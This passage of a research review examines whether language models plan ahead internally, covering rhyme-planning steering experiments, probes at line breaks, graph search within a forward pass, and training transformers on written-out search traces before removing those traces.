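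Mid-sized models have the mechanism, but it often fails to start. Multiplying the planned-noun features by five in examples that a model had got wrong greatly improved its use of "an" but barely changed its use of "a", which is the default and needs no plan. The smaller models can also find the right answer but get the grammar wrong, as on a similar task where they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

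Planning over a whole line is harder. The researchers gave the models 985 opening lines of couplets, and the 14B model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually wrote most of the second line with little planning. Features that mark the approaching end of a line then made it attend back to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound forward. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active a little earlier and helped produce a short phrase like "in the night".

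To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they were planning forward. But the wording they wrote under steering did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, because with the steering still on, they were just as likely to produce it after their original wording.

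### Twenty-three models and one position

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded more broadly that such planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters. They define forward and backward planning in much the same way but use simpler tools. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activations over 85 lines ending in each sound, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single token. They did this in 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 couplets per condition.

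Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of the models, usually about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply that word again. If the rest of the second line leads towards the rhyme, the model should often find it without seeing the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. In a separate task, steering at a question mark towards a different answer also changed the article before the answer from "an" to "a", as expected if the model had planned the noun.

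The regeneration test is the better evidence of planning. Steering at the last word of the first line changes the model's record of what it has to rhyme with, which would also change the rhyme of a model that improvised the second line and looked back for the rhyme only when it reached the final word. Steering at the newline is closer to the test on Claude, but its effect was pronounced only in two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

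Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the newline in 14 models from three families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word from that position. The probes worked better in larger models. They beat probes on the next token by 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 and by 0.38 in the largest. On ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the signal in couplets is not a general property of the activations.

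They then replaced the state at one token with its state from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the model adopted that rhyme. The table gives results for replacing the state at every layer, with 100 samples per figure.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
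| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the newline. In that model, replacing the last word's state stopped changing the rhyme at around layer 30, just as replacing the newline's state began to change it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. Patching only the route through these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for patching the newline's whole state at the best single layer.

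Even this may not be a plan like the one in the carrot poem. The five heads attend to the last word of the first line, so they could be copying its sound to a later position. Patching a copied "-ight" would change the rhyme even if the model had not yet considered "night" or "light". Ma and Rui raise a similar worry about their probes, which might detect rhyme information that had only accumulated at the newline. To distinguish planning a word from copying a sound, an experimenter could patch in the state from a couplet with the same rhyme but a different likely end word, and see whether the end word changes.

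### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree about how common planning is largely because they look for it in different places. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning if changing the end of the first line changes both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Ma and Rui test whether the model's state at the newline, before the second line begins, drives the rhyme, and they find this in one of 14 models. The results are compatible, since both studies found a strong newline effect in Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B.

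The conflict over backward planning is more substantial, because both Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second could point to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, and its rhyme signal may have masked a small contribution from the second line's wording. Positive results in Maar and colleagues' test would also fit planning only a few words ahead, as in "in the night". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme to two attention heads that read the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line.

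Small models seem not to use the newline at all. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) took the experiment previously done on Claude and repeated it on four open models of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the newline had a strong but very brief effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" opened the next line in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", but the line usually kept the original rhyme. To avoid relying on choosing the right features, Jacopin then replaced the newline's entire state with that from a poem that differed only in the word ending the previous line. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

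In the same work, when the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, injection worked at only one position, nearly always the last token. Most randomly chosen features also had their largest effect there, because an injection at the last token feeds almost directly into the next word. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, had earlier presented such a single-position peak as a replication of the planning site in Claude, but corrected this in July 2026. A peak at one position is evidence of planning only if it lies well before the word it changes, as in Claude.

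### Candidates in a list of animals

Couplets are of little use for studying how a model moves between candidates, since each line needs only one end word. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models with 2B to 9B parameters to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models list related animals together, such as sea creatures, and then switch to another group.

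The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), to see the candidates. It estimates how much an activation in a middle layer raises the chance of each word, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. In each layer, they took the 25 words with the strongest readings and counted the animals from the current group that the model had not yet named. As this count fell, the model became more likely to switch groups. In all but one of the models they could test this way, the count predicted switching better than the number of animals left in the whole group did. Readings for words related to the next group, such as "water", also rose before the switch, and steering towards a group made the model switch to it.

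This shows several candidates at once more clearly than the poems do. However, the lens measures what a model is disposed to say, so a short supply and a switch could both follow from the same prediction of the next word. The task also has no consequences to work out, because naming a shark doesn't affect whether a later answer succeeds. It involves retrieval and selection, but not the kind of look-ahead that Leela needs.

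### Graph search within a forward pass

Graph problems are more like the tasks on which small transformers learned backward chaining. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) described a small tree of connected rooms to the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and asked whether a path led to a goal room. The models had to answer yes or no, so any search had to happen before their first word.

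For each layer, the researchers found the two rooms whose internal states were most similar and treated that pair as the layer's step. They compared the resulting sequence with every order in which two standard algorithms, depth-first search and breadth-first search, could explore the tree. Breadth-first search visits all rooms one door away before going further. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search, even though matching steps didn't have to be in adjacent layers. The larger model fitted no better. In the 8B model, the final token attended more to the correct path than to the wrong one in 14 of 32 layers, and more to the wrong path in three. The states of the goal room and its closest rival also moved apart in the middle layers.

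Eberle and colleagues conclude that the models do not search exhaustively. But their comparison assumes that each layer takes one step, so it would miss a network that merged sets of reachable rooms at every token in parallel. Backward chaining would also match neither order, and they did see attention spread from each room to the rooms before it. Similar states and attention weights don't show what the answer depends on. Replacing one room's state with its state from a tree with different connections would test that directly.

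### Layers used in longer tasks

Csordás and colleagues found that a language model did not use deeper layers for harder questions. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) repeated some of those measurements on agents, which are models that work through a task over several turns, using tools and reading the results. The tasks involved research, programming and data tables.

They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the contributions of later layers. In a programming task with a 30B Qwen3 model, skipping middle and deep layers had little effect on later predictions in the first turn but a much larger one by the fourth. The pattern held in two separate sets of tasks and when Qwen3 processed records that another model had generated.

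Cui and Luo infer that agents use more depth as their reasoning becomes more complex. Part of the increase could come from text length, which grows with every turn. Their measure of dependence between layers takes the largest change at any position, so a longer text has more chances to produce a large value. Running the same test on equally long text that needs no planning would show how much of the increase comes from length.

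Their other measurements fit the earlier picture better. In Qwen3, layers redirected the internal state until about 40% of the way through the network and then mostly reinforced it, while the predicted words settled only after more than 90% of the layers. The researchers describe this later stretch as refinement. Deeper processing in later turns could therefore mean that an agent is keeping track of more material, or adjusting its next word more carefully, without considering more plans.

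## Training on written-out search and then removing it

In the studies so far, researchers mostly had to guess which algorithm a trained network might have learned. They can reduce this guesswork by training a transformer to write out the steps of a known search algorithm, including dead ends. They can then train it to answer without writing anything first, and look for the search in its hidden layers. Leela does not provide this test because it was trained on the results of tree search, without the lines the search explored.

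The network may compress the search into its layers, it may replace the search with heuristics, or its performance may collapse. These outcomes predict different things:

| | Compressed search | Heuristics | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct answers | Close to that of written search, until a problem needs more computation than the layers can do | Good on familiar kinds of problem, poor on others | Near chance |
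| Rejected candidates | Present, and editing them can change the choice | Absent, or present without effect | Perhaps left over in some layers, without effect |
| Value estimates | Change when distant consequences change | Follow features of the present state | None that affect the answer |
| Horizon | Grows with the number of layers | Has no clear relation to the layers | None |

### What the traces contain

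Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers at Meta to imitate the search algorithm A*, which keeps a list of places it could explore next. For each one it adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the cost that remains, and it always explores the place with the lowest total. In one of their mazes, the start is the cell (0, 2) and the goal is (1, 0):

| Cell | Moves so far | Estimated moves left | Total | What A* does |
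|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | 3 | 3 | Lists it and explores it |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Lists it and explores it |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | Lists it and explores it |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | Lists it but never explores it |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | Lists it, explores it and stops |

The trace records each of these operations with both numbers and ends with the path. The text contains all four signatures. (0, 0) and (1, 1) are rival candidates, the totals are value estimates, A* selects by comparing the totals, and it repeats this step until it reaches the goal. A network that had compressed this search would need to represent (1, 1) somewhere in its activations, although that cell is not on the path it writes.

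Lehnert and colleagues compared models trained on traces and solutions with models trained on solutions only. On mazes, the trace models were much better when training data was scarce (100,000 examples or fewer). For more than 90% of test mazes, they wrote traces thousands of tokens long with no wrong tokens. The gap was smaller on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes. With 45 million parameters, the trace model found an optimal solution to 90.8% of puzzles in at least one of 64 attempts, compared with 86.8% for the solution-only model. A solution-only model with about 750 million parameters reached 92.2%.

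The researchers then shortened the traces by having the Sokoban model write 32 for each training puzzle and training it further on the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, wrote traces 26.8% shorter than those of A* and found optimal solutions to 93.7% of puzzles. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that it had found a more efficient way to search. It could also have been doing some of the missing steps inside its layers, and trace length alone can't distinguish these explanations.

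In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They generated 500,000 search traces with 12 search strategies, and only about 57% of them reached the target. A 250-million-parameter model trained on these traces solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the same model trained on optimal solutions alone.

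These traces contain the states, the choices of what to explore, the backtracking and the checks against the target. Gandhi and colleagues left out the value of each state and the rules for discarding unpromising ones, expecting this to make a model more likely to form its own internal versions. A model that has learned to write such a trace may therefore already compute value estimates in its activations, since it has to predict which state the trace will explore next. The rest of the search is written out in the trace, much as it was for the transformers that chose the next state from a record in their input.

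### Direct answers on mazes

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) discusses how models might internalize search, under the name Meta Chain-of-Thought. It reproduces the maze results of Lehnert and colleagues, in which the solution-only models do about as well as the smaller trace models on small mazes but fall further behind as the mazes grow. Xiang and colleagues infer that models can internalize the reasoning for simple problems but not for complex ones.

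The curves fit that interpretation, but they also fit heuristics that work on small mazes and fail on large ones. The solution-only models never trained on traces, so they had no written search to internalize.

Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) provide a better comparison in *Dualformer*. They trained one model on traces with randomly missing parts. For each training maze, they kept the full trace with a probability of 45% and dropped all of it with a probability of 5%. In the remaining cases they dropped the entries for explored cells, sometimes the costs as well, and sometimes both the costs and 30% of the remaining entries. After training, a control token sets whether the model writes a trace or goes straight to the path.

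Training on written-out search made Dualformer better at solving mazes without writing out the search. When it wrote only the path, it found an optimal route through 80% of new 30 × 30 mazes in at least one of 64 attempts, compared with 30% for a model of the same design and size (15 million parameters) trained only on solutions. A best-of-64 score can be high even when single attempts rarely succeed, since a model that wrote an optimal path in only 2.5% of its attempts at every maze would also score 80%. But Su and colleagues also averaged over single attempts, giving each correct path more credit the closer it came to the shortest, and Dualformer scored above 0.9 out of 1.

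That doesn't mean Dualformer runs A* in its layers. Searchformer's traces for mazes of this size average more than 1,500 tokens, at five tokens per operation, so each records roughly 300 operations. A 15-million-parameter model of this design has six layers that read the maze and six that write the answer. Dualformer writes its path one cell at a time, so later moves get more forward passes, but it must choose its first move with about a dozen layers, too few to replay 300 operations one after another. It could instead use a parallel method, such as merging sets of reachable cells, or heuristics learned from the traces, which include the distance to the goal for every cell listed.

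Training on traces can also help for reasons that have little to do with the search they describe. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model on mazes, each paired with its correct path but with an A* trace from a different maze. The table gives the share of test mazes for which each model then wrote a correct path, with one column for each method of generating mazes.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer's mazes |
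|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

None of the correct paths from the swapped-trace model followed a valid trace, so the model must have worked out the route in its activations while writing unrelated text. This is close to the case we are interested in, a correct answer without a written search. But the methods in the first three columns normally produce mazes without loops, which dead-end filling can solve. On Searchformer's mazes, which can have loops, the swapped-trace model did much worse than the model trained on correct traces, though that model also had little success.

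### Removing the steps a few at a time

Two papers from 2026 remove written steps gradually, on tasks simple enough to analyse. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, mostly used counters. The model reads a list of numbers and has to give their total modulo *n*, which is the remainder after division by *n*. The written steps are the running totals. For the numbers 2, 1, 1, 2 and *n* = 3, these are 2, 0, 1 and 0, and the last one is the answer. Tsilivis and colleagues compared two orders of removal:

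| Stage | Text the model writes, removing from the left | Text the model writes, removing from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With lists of 15 to 25 numbers, transformers trained to give the answer directly failed, and those trained to write every step succeeded. When the researchers removed the steps from the left, each run either reached high accuracy without any written steps or did no better than chance. In a comparison on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, about a third of the runs exceeded 95% accuracy, the threshold for success, when steps were removed from the left, and none did when they were removed from the right.

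Tsilivis and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. At each stage, the model has to cover all the removed steps in one long leap, while the remaining steps stay small. Removing steps from the left keeps the leap in the same position, just after the input. Removing them from the right moves the leap at each stage, so the model has to keep relearning where to apply the harder operation.

If the network performed the removed steps one after another in its layers, depth should help. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on a counter modulo 7 with 25 steps, using networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers with about the same number of parameters, so the deeper ones were narrower. The wide, shallow networks succeeded more often. The 25-layer networks were poorly suited to the task, although they had enough layers to perform one step in each, and even one-layer networks could succeed on some counters.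 The researchers conclude that the network absorbs the steps across its width instead of performing them in successive layers.

The modulus also mattered, with counters modulo 11 and 13 harder to internalize than counters modulo 14, 15 and 16. The researchers prove that a transformer needs less width for a modulus that splits into small factors. For 14, it can track the remainders after division by 2 and by 7 and combine them. They conjecture that this makes such counters easier to learn. This does not explain the result for 16, which is a power of a single prime and by their formula needs as much width as a prime of that size would.

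Networks from successful runs often failed on unusual inputs. When the test lists contained mostly large numbers, networks that wrote out their steps lost little accuracy, but the others lost more, and their accuracy fell further as more steps were removed. The size of the totals might explain this. In training, 25 random numbers from 0 to 6 add up to 75 on average and nearly always to something between 45 and 105. In the shifted test they add up to about 120. A network that adds up the whole list and has learned remainders only for totals that appeared in training would have no learned remainder for 120, whereas a network that still took one small step at a time would never process a number above 12.

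For a related task, the researchers prove what the final network does. The task is to find the parity of some hidden bits in the input, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. With all the steps written out, a simplified one-layer transformer computes each running parity from the previous one. After training has removed the steps, it adds up all the relevant bits at once and applies a function that separates odd from even totals. If three relevant bits are all 1, the written steps are 1, 0, 1, whereas the final network computes a total of 3 and outputs 1. It no longer computes the intermediate parities, so they don't appear in its activations.

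Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also study parity in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, but their network still computes the steps after they are no longer written out. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity is the product of the relevant bits, and arrange the multiplications as a tree. With 16 relevant bits, the first level of written steps has 8 products of pairs, the next two have 4 and 2, and the last is the answer. Training starts with every step written out. Each later stage replaces the lowest remaining level, about half of the steps still visible, with blank padding, so a tree for *k* bits takes only log₂ *k* stages, or 4 for 16 bits.

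They prove that a transformer with log₂ *k* layers learns the task this way from a manageable number of examples, and trained a four-layer network to check. It reached 100% accuracy with all the steps blanked out. Its attention maps show that each position standing for a product attends almost entirely to the two values that the product combines. The first layer forms the pairs, the second multiplies the pairs, and so on up the tree. The blank positions serve as working memory, like the commas in the small transformer that climbed trees.

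Part of this layout comes from the design. Huang and colleagues fixed the gates that decide which positions each layer may update and the mask that lets a position attend only to lower levels, and both match the tree. The network had to learn which two values to combine, but not that each level should have its own layer. The networks of Tsilivis and colleagues, which did not have these constraints, seem to have found a shallower solution.

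### Moved computation and moved search

Neither task involves evaluating candidates and rejecting some, because a counter has exactly one next total and a product has exactly one value. The results show that training can move a written computation into the network's layers, sometimes in a changed form, but not that it can do the same with a search.

A search is harder to move into the layers than a running total, for at least two reasons. The next line of an A* trace depends on comparing every place still open, so the layers would have to hold many candidates instead of a single number. The length of a search also varies from problem to problem, and these experiments fixed the number of steps in advance.

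The word "internalize" can hide this difference. Tsilivis and colleagues say a network internalizes a slower procedure if, with new weights, it gives the same answers faster. One of their examples is Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which scored positions with a weighted sum of features. The program adjusted the weights until the sum matched the result of a minimax search that used the same formula at its leaves. In their terms, the formula was learning to internalize the search. But a weighted sum of features of the present position is a heuristic that involves no search over moves. Matching outputs therefore do not show whether a network has compressed the search or replaced it with a heuristic.

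### What an experiment would have to show

A search for studies that removed search traces and then examined the model's activations turned up none. Two neighbouring lines of work come close.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, describe a chess model, DiffuSearch, that writes out future moves and positions, but not in order. They trained it on lines of best play from Stockfish. Given a position, it starts with noise in place of the next four moves and the three positions between them. Over 20 rounds, it fills in every token, erases the ones it is least confident about, and tries again, so its guess about a later position can change its first move.

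With training data from 10,000 games, DiffuSearch chose Stockfish's move in 41.31% of test positions. A transformer of the same size that predicts only the next move did so in 22.10%, or 27.34% when combined with a 100-simulation tree search. DiffuSearch's score fell to 15.07% when it predicted future moves without the positions between them, so predicting those positions helps. Ye and colleagues call the method implicit search. In this report's terms, it is look-ahead along one line that the model revises repeatedly. The line stays readable in the output tokens, and the training lines contain no rejected alternatives.

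The other line of work looks inside a model that still writes its traces. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a transformer in which a small component, the router, picks the next layer to run from a shared set. They trained it on written maze searches by five algorithms, which share one text format and differ only in the order they explore cells. When the researchers forced the sequence of layers typical of one algorithm, the model explored the maze in that algorithm's order close to 100% of the time. What the model explores next therefore depends on identifiable internal computation, even though the record of the search is in the text.

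The missing experiment would combine these methods on problems with real alternatives, such as mazes with loops, where two routes of different length lead to the goal. Researchers would train one model on traces and then gradually remove them, and train an identical model on solutions alone. The mazes should be small enough for the layers to search them in parallel, because otherwise performance would probably collapse as the traces are removed.

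Before removing the written traces, the researchers should check that the model uses them. *Beyond Semantics* gives a reason to doubt that it does. The researchers could change a written cost halfway through a trace and see whether the path changes. If it doesn't, there is no written search to compress.

After the removal, the old traces provide labels for rejected candidates, which the probes on the Sokoban agent lacked. A* records the cells it listed but never used, and their costs, so a probe can train on them directly. The probe should do better on the model that once wrote traces than on its twin, in pairs of mazes that differ only on the rejected route. A probe for the order in which A* explored might still fail, as a probe for running parities would in the one-layer network, so researchers should also look for quantities that any search would need, such as the length of each route.

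The decisive test is to edit the model's activations. Suppose the left-hand route through a maze takes 7 moves, the right-hand route takes 9, and the model answers "left". If the model has compressed a search, some activation should represent the 9. Changing it to 8 should leave the answer alone, and changing it to 6 should switch the answer to "right" and make the rest of the written path follow the right-hand route. For longer routes, the edit should need more layers to take effect. A model that relies on heuristics might also answer "left", for instance because that route heads towards the goal, but it would have no such activation to edit. Its accuracy should also fall on mazes where the shorter route starts by heading away from the goal.
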